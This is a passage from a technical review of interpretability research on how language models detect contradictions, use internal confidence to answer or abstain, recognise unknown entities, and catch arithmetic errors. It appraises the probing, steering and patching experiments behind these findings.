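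The result is good evidence against a clean, general detector among the latents Hardy and Padó selected, but weaker evidence against partly selective ones. They suggest that their score may have missed the right latents, that the autoencoders may have merged them with others, or that the signal may be spread over several layers. The models may also have no separate detector. A model can make "the dogs barks" improbable by giving "barks" a low probability after "dogs", without a further state that marks the sentence as a violation. Likewise, a model could reject a statement without representing that it is incompatible with another.

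### Contrast-consistent search

One method seems to build contradiction into the search for a truth signal. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without using labels. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and runs the model on each separately. It subtracts the average state for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" state, and does the same for "No", to remove the effect of the answer word itself. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises

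$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. With $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers when adjusted for their bias towards particular labels. A misleading prompt containing a series of wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's internal states evidently contained information about the right answer that its output did not reflect.

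None of this shows that the model checks for contradictions. The model processes the two texts in separate runs, and the experimenter compares them only afterwards, in the loss function used to train the probe.

The constraint also doesn't single out truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. For example, $h$ could be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. If $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero even though $h$ has nothing to do with truth.

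This proves only that such probes exist, not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and ran CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS then told positive reviews from negative ones no better than chance, and in many training runs the probe separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When they instead added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS mostly recovered Alice's opinion. CCS tends to find the most prominent feature in the model's hidden states, and that feature may not be truth.

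Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, extended CCS to pairs of opposed claims, such as a harmful stereotype and its negation. Their Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both claims or rejects both. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities for one claim followed by "Yes" and "No", and $q^+$ and $q^-$ are those for the opposing claim, the index is

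$$p^+ q^+ + p^- q^-.$$

If the probe assigns 0.85 and 0.88 to the two "Yes" texts and the complementary values to the "No" texts, the index is about 0.77. A probe that assigns 0.5 to every text produces an index of 0.5, so a middling value may reflect uncertainty. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This worsened the scores of models whose states had separated the claims well, which suggests that the probe's readings in those models depended on the negation. But the index compares texts that the model processed separately, so it can reveal inconsistent readings without showing that the model represents the inconsistency.

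### Whether one statement's truth affects another's

Testing whether a model relates two statements requires putting both in the same prompt. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) did this with pairs such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet", as well as contradictory pairs. They used CCS and several other probing methods to find truth directions in Llama 2 and OLMo models. The probability that the probes assigned to the second statement generally depended on the first. But it often also changed when they replaced the first statement with an unrelated one or with random characters, so part of the effect was unrelated to logic.

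They then moved the model's state for the first statement along the truth direction and measured where the second statement fell on that same direction. The results suggest that the first statement causally affects how the model represents the second, partly through this direction. This is closer to a mechanism for contradiction than anything CCS alone can show, because the model processes both statements in one run and the edit directly changes only how it represents the first. Schouten and colleagues measured the effect with a probe, so their results don't show how much the edit would change the model's verdict. The mechanism also doesn't require a separate state meaning "these cannot both be true", because a model could account for the incompatibility by representing the second statement as less likely whenever it represents the first as true.

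## Does internal uncertainty decide whether a model answers or abstains?

A model that doesn't know who won a prize can name someone anyway or abstain. To abstain at the right times, it needs some internal sign of what it knows, such as how strongly it favours one answer or whether it recognises a name in the question. It could also abstain for cruder reasons, such as the topic or a cautious prompt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in four phases.

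### Confidence measured before abstention is possible

In Phase 1, models answered 1,000 difficult factual questions by choosing one of four numbered options. A model's confidence was the probability it gave to the option it chose. Raw probabilities tend to be too high, so Kumaran and colleagues divided the logits by a constant, fitted on 1,000 other questions, to make confidence match accuracy more closely. This doesn't change which option has the highest probability. In a separate run, each model was given its own answer and rated how likely it was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

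Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Kumaran and colleagues then predicted these abstentions from the Phase 1 confidence $C$:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

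The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence $C$ equals $-\beta_0/\beta_C$, its implicit threshold. Further versions of the formula added the question's difficulty, its general meaning and the availability of relevant Wikipedia text, but confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these.

The reported threshold for GPT-4o is about 77%, which matches the supplement's fit with all the predictors. But the fit with confidence alone has an intercept of 2.746 and a slope of −4.871, which puts the threshold at 2.746/4.871, or 56%. Adding predictors that hardly matter shouldn't move the threshold by 20 points, so one of the two sets of coefficients probably contains an error. The reported thresholds for the other models were 38% for Gemma 3 27B, 68% for Qwen 80B and 74% for DeepSeek 671B.

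Phase 4 varied the rule. The prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. Both the stated threshold and the Phase 1 confidence predicted abstention, with effects of similar size in GPT-4o. The fitted threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain was

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6,$$

with both quantities in percent. At 80% confidence this gives 46%, so a model told to answer whenever it was more than 60% confident would usually abstain. DeepSeek came closest to weighting its confidence and the threshold equally (a coefficient of 1.05 instead of 1.80). Gemma barely responded to the original instruction, and the results for it come from the most effective of 20 rewordings.

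The confidence in these analyses comes from a prompt with no option to abstain, so it can't be a by-product of the decision to abstain. Phases 2 and 4 are therefore good evidence that confidence and abstention are associated, but the association is moderate. In Phase 2, confidence alone gave a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.106, where 0 means no improvement over predicting the average abstention rate and 1 is a perfect fit.

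The model's internal state seems to hold some information about whether it will abstain that the probabilities miss. In all four models, the self-ratings predicted abstention even after accounting for the probabilities, although they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, against 0.63 to 0.75). In Gemma, the internal state just before the Phase 1 answer predicted Phase 2 abstention better still. The part of that prediction that neither confidence measure explained had an AUROC of 0.77. Kumaran and colleagues say they don't know what this extra information is. It apparently isn't hidden knowledge of whether the answer is right, because a probe for correctness added nothing (0.51).

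### Steering confidence in Gemma

Phase 3 tested causation by steering Gemma. For each question in Phase 2, Kumaran and colleagues computed a margin,

$$m = \max_{i \le 4} C_i - C_5,$$

where $C_5$ is the calibrated probability of the option to abstain. From the questions that Gemma had answered correctly, they took 25 with large margins and 25 with small ones, balanced so that no option number dominated either group. The steering vector was the difference between the average states of the two groups at the last token of the prompt. They scaled it to 3% of the typical length of the state, multiplied it by up to 2 in either direction, and added it at one layer at a time while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

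Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. At the strongest settings, steering towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5% and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The rate changed steadily with the strength of the edit in both directions, which generic disruption would be unlikely to produce. The edits were also small, at no more than 6% of the state's length.

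But neither the paper nor its supplement reports steering with random directions, so we can't tell how much a random edit of the same size would change the results. The paper also doesn't compare the size of the edit with the natural spread of states along the vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an edit that is small compared with the whole state can still be large compared with that spread.

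A bigger problem is that the vector may partly be a direction for the token "5", because it contrasts states in which option 5 is far behind with states in which it is nearly level. Restricting the examples to questions that Gemma answered keeps the final choice constant, but the margin still varies. The option to abstain was also the same token on every question, unlike the answers in Assefa and Cho's source-choice experiment, so a fixed vector could favour it just by raising that token's logit.

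The vector worked best around layer 31, in the middle of the network. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector acts on a confidence signal upstream of the logits. This is plausible, but a middle layer could equally contain an early preference for option 5, the abstention option. Giving that option a different number on each question would help distinguish these explanations. So would building the vector from Phase 1 states, where the model has no option to abstain. A linear probe on those states accounts for 58% of the variance in confidence, so the probe's direction is one to try.

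If steering lowered an informative confidence signal, Gemma should have kept answering the questions it was most likely to get right. At the strongest setting towards low confidence, it answered only a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Without steering, on the full set of 1,000 questions, it answered 41.6% correctly and 31.2% incorrectly, so about 57% of its answers were right. The extra abstentions therefore seem to have removed right and wrong answers at almost the same rate. Gemma's confidence is a weak guide to its accuracy, so even a real loss of confidence might raise accuracy only slightly. But a plain push towards option 5 could produce much the same result.

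### The mediation analysis

To find out how the steering worked, Kumaran and colleagues used *mediation analysis*, a statistical method that divides an effect among possible intermediate steps. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure, which prevents strokes. One regression estimates how much the drug lowers blood pressure, and another estimates how much blood pressure affects strokes when the dose is held constant. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the drug's effect on strokes that comes from lowering blood pressure.

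In Gemma, the cause was steering strength, the outcome was whether the model abstained, and there were two mediators. *Confidence redistribution* was the change in the best real option's probability minus the change in the abstention option's probability. *Policy shift* was the change in how likely the model was to abstain at a given level of confidence.

| Path | Effect on the log-odds of abstaining, per unit of steering |
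|---|---|
| Through confidence redistribution | 0.11 × −5.15, or about −0.55 |
| Through policy shift | −0.0038 × 56.6, or about −0.22 |
| Neither | −0.32 |
| Total, estimated separately | −0.82 |

The 67.1% figure is the effect through confidence redistribution divided by the total effect. The effects through the three paths add up to −1.09, while the total effect is −0.82, so 67.1% isn't a share in the ordinary sense. Kumaran and colleagues explain that effects need not add up in a logistic model. Confidence redistribution accounts for about half of the three paths' sum.

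More seriously, the first mediator is almost the outcome itself. Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when $m$ was negative. The mediator is the change in $m$:

$$M_1 = m_{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

Before steering, the best real option averaged 0.37 and the abstention option 0.25, a margin of 0.12. If steering lowers the margin by 0.15 on a question with this margin, the margin becomes −0.03 and the model abstains. The original margin and $M_1$ together determine the outcome. In the drug example, this would be like using the number of blocked brain arteries as the mediator for strokes.

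The mediation analysis was therefore almost certain to attribute a large share of the effect to confidence redistribution, whatever the vector did inside the network. A vector that only raised the logit of "5" would also reduce $m$ and pass the same test. The second mediator has a similar weakness because it comes from curves fitted to the abstentions. Controlling for question difficulty left the result nearly unchanged at 71.0%, but it doesn't address this problem.

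Phase 3 shows that a small edit can control abstention, and Phases 2 and 4 show that confidence, measured independently, predicts it. Together, these results make it likely that confidence contributes to the decision to answer or abstain, but they don't establish that the steering vector represents the same confidence measured in Phase 1.

### Latents for known and unknown entities

Other research looks for an internal signal that a model can recall facts about a question's subject, such as the film in "Who directed *12 Angry Men*?" In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal with SAEs trained on Gemma 2. They asked the base model, which has no chat training, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong.

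For each SAE latent they measured how often it was active on the last token of the name. They scored latent $j$ as a detector of unknown entities by

$$s_j = \min_t \left( f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{known}}_{j,t} \right),$$

where $f$ is the fraction of entities of type $t$ on which the latent is active. Taking the minimum over the four types favours latents that work for all of them. The best one was active on invented or altered names such as "20 Angry Men" and the song "Turquoise Submarine". A second latent, with the opposite pattern, was active on names the model knew.

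Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model abstain almost every time, far more often than adding the directions of ten random latents. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced abstention, and in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. When they edited every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it could not write along the unknown-entity direction, abstention fell sharply.

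They also found a possible mechanism. Later attention heads normally recall a fact by fetching it from the position of the name, and the unknown-entity direction reduces these heads' attention to that position. Steering might therefore cause abstention by preventing recall, much as the edits of Farahani and colleagues seem to have blocked copying from a document. The added vector was about twice as long as the state, so it could well have disrupted recall without reproducing anything the model ordinarily does.

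### The latents at natural values

Che and Li tested whether the same two latents matter at ordinary values. They first reproduced the original effect. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering raised abstention from 33.0% to 79.0%. The original scoring method, which searched for stock phrases, would have put the steered rate at 92.3%. Che and Li instead labeled responses with a language model, which they checked against human annotators, and didn't count a response as abstention if it expressed doubt but still gave an answer.

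The unknown-entity latent had a median value of 4.8 on unedited prompts and never exceeded 31.7. Steering raised it to about 118. On 400 new questions, Che and Li set the latent at only the last token of the name, either to about 118 or to 15.5, which is near the top of its ordinary range.

| Value of the latent | Questions on which the model abstained |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% |
| 15.5 | 38.5% |
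| About 118 | 49.0% |

The change within the natural range was 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). The extreme value added only 12 points, while the original steering added 46. The original steering reached the same value at the name but also edited every later token of the prompt. Most of the published effect therefore probably comes from editing those later tokens, which are closer to the reply and where the latent would not normally carry information about a name.

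Exchanging a latent's natural values between matched prompts, through installation or removal, also had small effects. Gemma abstained on 86 of 148 questions about unknown entities and 45 of 148 about matched known ones. Installing the unknown-entity latent's value reproduced 12% of this difference, and removing it eliminated 7%. For the known-entity latent, installation gave 5% and removal 20%. These estimates are imprecise. The interval for the 12% estimate runs from −10% to 34%, so the unknown-entity latent might account for a third of the difference or none of it.

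Another test of the known-entity latent used pairs of names for the same thing, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the entire state from the common name into the prompt with the rare one recovered 10.6 points. Copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points (interval −2.0 to 1.6). The information that improves recall is therefore present at that token, but this latent carries no noticeable part of it.

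These results don't quite overturn the experiment in which Ferrando and colleagues blocked a direction throughout the network. Che and Li edited one token at one layer, and they found that such an edit can miss much of a direction's effect. Removing a direction for refusing instructions at a single site lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and position lowered them by 45. Blocking a direction everywhere, though, also removes anything else the model writes along it. The model may well use something in that direction to abstain, but the evidence that it uses this particular latent is weak.

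### Directions that carry more of the signal

The single latent may have failed because the SAE split familiarity across several latents, so Che and Li also tested mean-difference directions between known and unknown entities in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the directions on separate entities, and read and edited them at the last token of the name in layer 15.

| Signal | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
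|---|---|---|---|
| Llama direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Gemma direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Gemma unknown-entity latent | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Gemma known-entity latent | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |

Llama abstained on 120 of 400 questions about known entities and 299 of 400 about unknown ones. Giving the known entities the direction's "unknown" value raised abstentions from 120 to 280. Giving the unknown entities the "known" value lowered abstentions only from 299 to 287. A sign of unfamiliarity at the name is thus enough to raise abstention nearly to the level for unknown entities, but the model abstains on unknown entities almost as often without it.

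Redundancy would explain this, since the model might encode the same signal elsewhere or abstain later when it fails to retrieve the fact. Restoring the direction after an upstream edit recovered about a quarter of the lost abstentions, which is consistent with the direction being one of several routes to abstention.

The pattern is reversed in Gemma. Setting the direction to its "known" value cut abstention on unknown entities from 86 of 148 to 61, more than half of the natural gap between unknown and known entities. Setting it to its "unknown" value raised abstention on known entities only from 45 to 56. Abstention seems to require both the direction's "unknown" value and something else. For instance, the model may still retrieve facts about a known entity and keep answering even when the name looks unfamiliar, but this is a guess that nobody has tested here.

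The Llama result is better evidence for a causal role than the steering of confidence in Gemma 3, because Che and Li fitted the direction on the model's knowledge, not on whether it abstained, and used only naturally occurring values. However, the result concerns familiarity with an entity, which is narrower than confidence in an answer. For example, a model can recognise a film but have low confidence about who directed it.

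### Detection without control

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, report a wider gap between detection and behavior in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model about 50 invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the model made up an answer for about 70% of the invented ones. One attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly (0.993), which suggests that the model's internal signal reflects more than the odd spelling of invented names.

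This signal was much easier to detect than to use for controlling abstention. Steering with the mean difference between invented and real entities made the model abstain less often. One latent was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but multiplying it by up to 50 had no effect on abstention. This latent was in a later layer than the ones Ferrando and colleagues steered, so the two results don't contradict each other. The post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* also reports that Llama 3.1 8B clearly represents whether a question has an answer, but that this representation is separate from the model's tendency to abstain.

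Galeone and colleagues had more success with directions built from the model's final matrix, which has one row for each token. For a "detection" direction, they averaged the rows for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". They built a "refusal" direction the same way, subtracting the average for words such as "Yes" and "The" from the average for words such as "No" and "cannot". The two directions were about 83 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.12). They then tilted the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and added the result in the last six layers. This raised abstention on plausible-sounding fakes from 13% to 60%, with one false refusal among 55 real questions.

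The tilt may not matter. In a preliminary test on 20 invented entities, the model abstained on 12 without steering, on 17 with the untilted direction and on 18 with the tilted one. The larger test did not include the untilted direction. Because both directions consist of the rows for opening words, adding them near the end of the network pushes the model to begin its reply with those words. Steering therefore gives useful control over how a reply starts, but this doesn't show that the internal detection of fake entities is connected to abstention.

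The angle doesn't explain the behaviour either, as Galeone and colleagues acknowledge. Llama 3.2 1B had a similar cosine (0.20) and refused to answer any question about an invented entity. The angle also depends on which words count as cautious or compliant. For example, "It" counted as cautious in the first list and as compliant in the second.

The effect of editing many latents at once can be mistaken for better judgement. Vicentino (2026), in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search for entity latents in Qwen3.6-27B. The best latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering with it did not make the model better at choosing when to abstain. Ablating 200 latents together had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than ablating random sets of the same size, which would pass the usual control. But when Vicentino checked the answers,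 the ablation had made the model fabricate more. For known entities, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and right answers had fallen from 8% to none. The model got only 8% right on supposedly known entities even before the ablation, so the "known" label may not mean much in this test.

### Uncertainty features in logic puzzles

A model may also be uncertain because the prompt leaves a question open, for example when it contains two conflicting documents. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) studies this kind of uncertainty with short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue box. The right response is that it might be, or "I don't know". In a matching puzzle, the pencil isn't in the red box either, so it must be in the blue one.

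Qwen3-4B did well on the matching puzzles but was often too certain about the open ones. It was wrongly certain in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence in its own words, 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

Mazzaccara and colleagues looked for the cause with a *transcoder*, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input through sparse features. They ranked features by how much more active each was on open puzzles and how strongly it pushed the next token towards "might" or "could" and away from "is" or "did", then kept the top 20. Setting these to zero on puzzles where the model had correctly expressed uncertainty cut its accuracy from 99% to 0%, while removing random features had almost no effect. Removing the top 20 features for certainty changed nothing. They conclude that certainty is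 the model's default and that a small group of features overrides it.

The ranking favored features that promote "might" and "could", so it isn't surprising that removing them prevents the model from writing those words. The test on abstention is more informative, because "I don't know" uses different words. Multiplying the same features by 3 turned 30 of 82 wrongly committed answers into "I don't know" and raised accuracy on the open puzzles from 72.7% to 82.7%. The features also transferred to Chinese and Italian versions of the sentence-completion task, so they seem to represent something more general than a few English words.

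However, Mazzaccara and colleagues boosted the features only on puzzles that the model had got wrong by being too certain, where any push towards "I don't know" can only help. Without the same boost on puzzles that have a definite answer, we can't tell whether the features made the model more sensitive to missing information or just more inclined to abstain. This kind of test matters because Yuan and Vlachos's steering looked perfect until they applied it to entailments. Mazzaccara and colleagues also only boosted the features and didn't suppress them, so we don't know whether the model's own abstentions depend on them.

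The boost had almost no effect on the numerical ratings. Only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings fell below 5, because the model already gave 5 an average probability of 0.95. The same internal change could alter a sentence, and sometimes produce an abstention, without changing the confidence score.

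## How does a model detect an arithmetic error, and can the detection be switched on?

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found that four small models check arithmetic mostly by comparing the numbers in the text rather than redoing the calculation. Each prompt contained a short word problem, a worked solution and the unfinished sentence "The above reasoning is", which the model had to complete with a word such as "valid" or "invalid".

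Suppose Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. One flawed solution might read "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and another might read "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". Comparing the two totals exposes the error only in the first solution, because the second repeats the wrong total.

The table shows how often each model rejected the flawed solution in a pair and accepted the matching correct one. Both verdicts had to be right, so a model that always gave the same verdict would score zero.

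| Model | Wrong sum only | Wrong final answer only | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

On repeated errors, Qwen-2.5-1.5B scored 12.39% because it called most flawed solutions valid. The version trained for mathematics was the best of the four at catching mismatches but the worst at catching repeated errors, so its near-perfect scores on mismatches can't have come from redoing the sums.

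### Heads that compare digits

Bertolazzi and colleagues used a fast approximation to patching to estimate how much each connection in the network contributes to the verdict. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the full difference in logits between "valid" and "invalid". Many of these connections were in the middle layers at the final answer, the first point in the text where the model can compare the two totals.

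Some of the attention heads there, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call *consistency heads*, attend strongly between matching digits. Qwen splits 13 into two tokens, "1" and "3". Every total in the experiment lay between 10 and 19, so only the second digits could differ. When the totals agreed, one head in layer 12 attended strongly from each digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the sum. When the second digits differed, it attended strongly only between the first digits. Repeating the same wrong total in both places produced the same pattern as a correct solution.

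To test whether the heads affect the verdict, they ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on repeated errors but replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with those from a prompt in which only the sum was wrong. This made the model much better at rejecting the repeated errors, and similar patches worked in the other three models. They also patched six random heads as a control, and conclude from the contrast that a few consistency heads can control the verdict.

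The patch adds a mismatch signal to a text whose totals match. If the model then answers "invalid", its answer is correct for the wrong reason, and the same patch would probably make it reject a correct solution. The patch is therefore a poor way to fix errors, but a good test of whether a mismatch signal can change a verdict.

The test has two weaknesses. First, Bertolazzi and colleagues multiplied the copied attention patterns by 3.1 in Qwen and by up to 3.4 in the other models. A head's attention weights normally sum to 1, so the edit went well beyond the natural range. It shows that the heads can control the model's output, but not that their normal activity is enough to do so. Second, the random heads used for comparison were only loosely matched to the consistency heads, since all six consistency heads were in layers 12 and 13 and none of the random ones were.

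They did not try the reverse patch, which would give the heads a matching pattern when the totals differ. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) provides related evidence that disabling as few as three attention heads could stop a model from verifying its answers. That model also checked its answers against information in the prompt.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It tested several published or automatically extracted circuits (small subnetworks meant to explain a behaviour) on a task where GPT-2 must choose between two names. With the rest of the network's activations replaced by averages, the circuits gave the same answer as the model on at least 97.3% of the prompts it got right, but on at most 41.7% of those it got wrong. Bertolazzi and colleagues also built their circuits from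 prompts that the models had judged correctly. However, their explanation predicted a specific failure on repeated errors, which all four models then showed.

### The correct sum comes too late

All four models did complete equations such as "5 + 8 =" correctly every time. Bertolazzi and colleagues use "validation gap" to mean both this difference in performance between computing and checking and the separation they found between the parts of the network that do each.

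The components that compute the sum are mostly in the higher layers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a linear probe could decode the correct total from the residual stream only in those layers, after the middle layers had already compared the digits.

The order matters because a head in layer 12 can read earlier tokens only as they stood after layer 11. If the correct total first appears in layer 20, no head in layer 12 can use it, even when the model is processing a much later token. The architecture would allow a head in one of the last layers to read the total and catch the error, but the models apparently haven't learned to do this reliably.

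Differences between the models only partly support this explanation. Phi caught the most repeated errors, and the correct total was partly readable in its middle layers. But according to a figure caption in the paper, accuracy was also moderate in the middle layers of the mathematical Qwen model, which caught the fewest.

### Supplying the sum early

If the model computes the sum in too late a layer, supplying it in an earlier one should help. After "5 + 8 = 1", Qwen predicts 3 as the next digit, and its state encodes that prediction by layer 22. Bertolazzi and colleagues added this layer-22 state to layer 1 at the next token, where the flawed solution has a 6. This made the prediction available to all later layers, including those with consistency heads.

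Detection of repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on errors in the sum alone did not fall much. The Qwen math model and Phi also improved significantly, while Llama improved less.

One plausible explanation is that the edit creates a mismatch that the consistency heads can detect. The token "6" in the sum now also carries information about a 3, so it no longer matches the 6 in the final answer. In a correct solution, the added 3 would agree with the text. This edit is better than a fixed steering vector because what it adds depends on the sum, so it can distinguish correct solutions from flawed ones.

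But the layer-22 state also contains other information, some of which could push the model towards "invalid" regardless of the sum. Bertolazzi and colleagues don't specify whether they also applied the edit to the correct solution in each pair. If they didn't, such a push could explain the whole gain. A useful control would be to add the state from a different sum to a correct solution. The model should then reject that solution.

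Even with these gaps, this is some of the strongest evidence that an internal sign of contradiction can produce a verdict. When an error is repeated, there is an error but no mismatch, so the two can be tested separately. The verdicts mostly follow the mismatch, and changing the heads that detect it changes the verdict. Most studies of conflicting documents don't separate mismatch from error.

The result may not apply widely. The largest model had 3.8 billion parameters, and only 45 ordered pairs of single digits have a two-digit sum. The prompts also asked for a verdict, whereas in the bridge example nobody asks the model whether the dates agree.

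### Checks in larger models

Later work has found causal signals of error in larger models, though on different tasks. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then judge its own answers. It accepted 98% of the correct answers and 68% of the wrong ones. The prompt contained only one answer, so the model couldn't have caught the other 32% of wrong answers by comparing two totals, as the consistency heads do.

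Kumaran and colleagues looked for the signal at the line break just after the answer. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages almost eliminated the model's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original state at the line break in layer 30 then recovered about 74% of that ability. Ablating the line break alone had almost no effect, but ablating it together with the answer's last token did more damage in some layers than ablating the last token alone. The two positions seem to carry the signal redundantly.

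This resembles Che and Li's rescue test and is good evidence that information at the line break can drive the verdict. But the restored state might also carry the answer itself, with later layers computing the verdict from it. At some later tokens, a probe could predict the verdict just as well, but restoring those states recovered nothing.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) steered reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters using a single "critique vector", computed by comparing runs containing a planted arithmetic error with ordinary runs. Adding the vector raised accuracy at finding the wrong step in flawed mathematical solutions by about 5 points, and subtracting it lowered accuracy. In a few cases, adding it also made the models report errors in correct solutions, but the loss in accuracy was small. The vector seems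 to improve error detection somewhat, but its effect is far smaller than the 81-point effect of supplying the correct sum.

### How a wrong answer changes the internal state

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) compared language models' internal states after correct and incorrect answers to the same prompts. One of the 300 prompts is about which number to dial for an ambulance in the US, followed by either "911" or "999". In LLaMA-2 13B, the states after the two answers differed most about a third of the way through the network, where a probe for correctness also worked best, and then became more similar. Signs of a factual error may therefore appear earlier in the network than a computed sum does in Bertolazzi and colleagues' models, though the two studies used different models and methods.

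Marín also used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the two answers. After the model read the wrong answer, the correct one's share fell to 8% in the later layers of the two largest models, which Marín interprets as active suppression caused by a conflict with stored knowledge. But after the model read the correct answer, the probabilities favoured that one. In both cases they came to favour the answer the model had just read, which could happen without any conflict. Marín didn't intervene on the states, so we can't tell from these measurements whether a conflict caused the fall.

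Marín also found none of these effects in Qwen2 1.5B and suggests that they require a larger model. A measurement fault seems at least as likely, because the states after the two answers were more than 99% similar in every layer, as if the model had barely encoded which answer it read.

### Probes for a model's own arithmetic errors

In Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiment, the prompt contained the mistake. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied mistakes a model was about to make itself. They gave Gemma 2 2B additions such as 327 + 471 and probed its internal state at the equals sign, just before it answered. They focused on the hundreds digit, where most of its errors occurred.

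One set of probes predicted the digit the model would write, and another predicted the correct digit. Both were over 90% accurate in the last layers. The model was wrong on half of the test questions, so a probe that only predicted the model's own answer would have matched the correct digit about half the time. Comparing the two predictions, or training a single probe to predict whether the model's answer was correct, identified errors with over 90% accuracy.

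Sun and colleagues argue that the probes were not doing the addition themselves, because other probes could read the digits of both numbers in layer 5, while the correct total became readable only much later. They cautiously conclude that the late layers contain partial, noisy information about the result, which the probes learn to refine.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) suggests what that information might be. Its probe read the sum of a column, before any carry, with 89% accuracy on a set where half of the model's outputs were wrong. The errors seem to come mostly from the carry. For 327 + 485, for example, a model might correctly add 3 and 4 in the hundreds column but miss the carried 1, and write 712 instead of 812. Its state would then contain most of what a probe needs to find the correct digit, but not a correct answer that the model failed to use.

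Sun and colleagues then used their error detector on the steps of the model's solutions to word problems. Probes trained on plain sums still identified errors with about 85% accuracy. Out of 685 steps, the detector flagged 178 real errors and 22 correct steps. After each flagged step, they added a message saying the step looked wrong and had the model redo it. With the best messages, the model corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. With a more forceful message, it corrected only 16 errors and made one correct step wrong.

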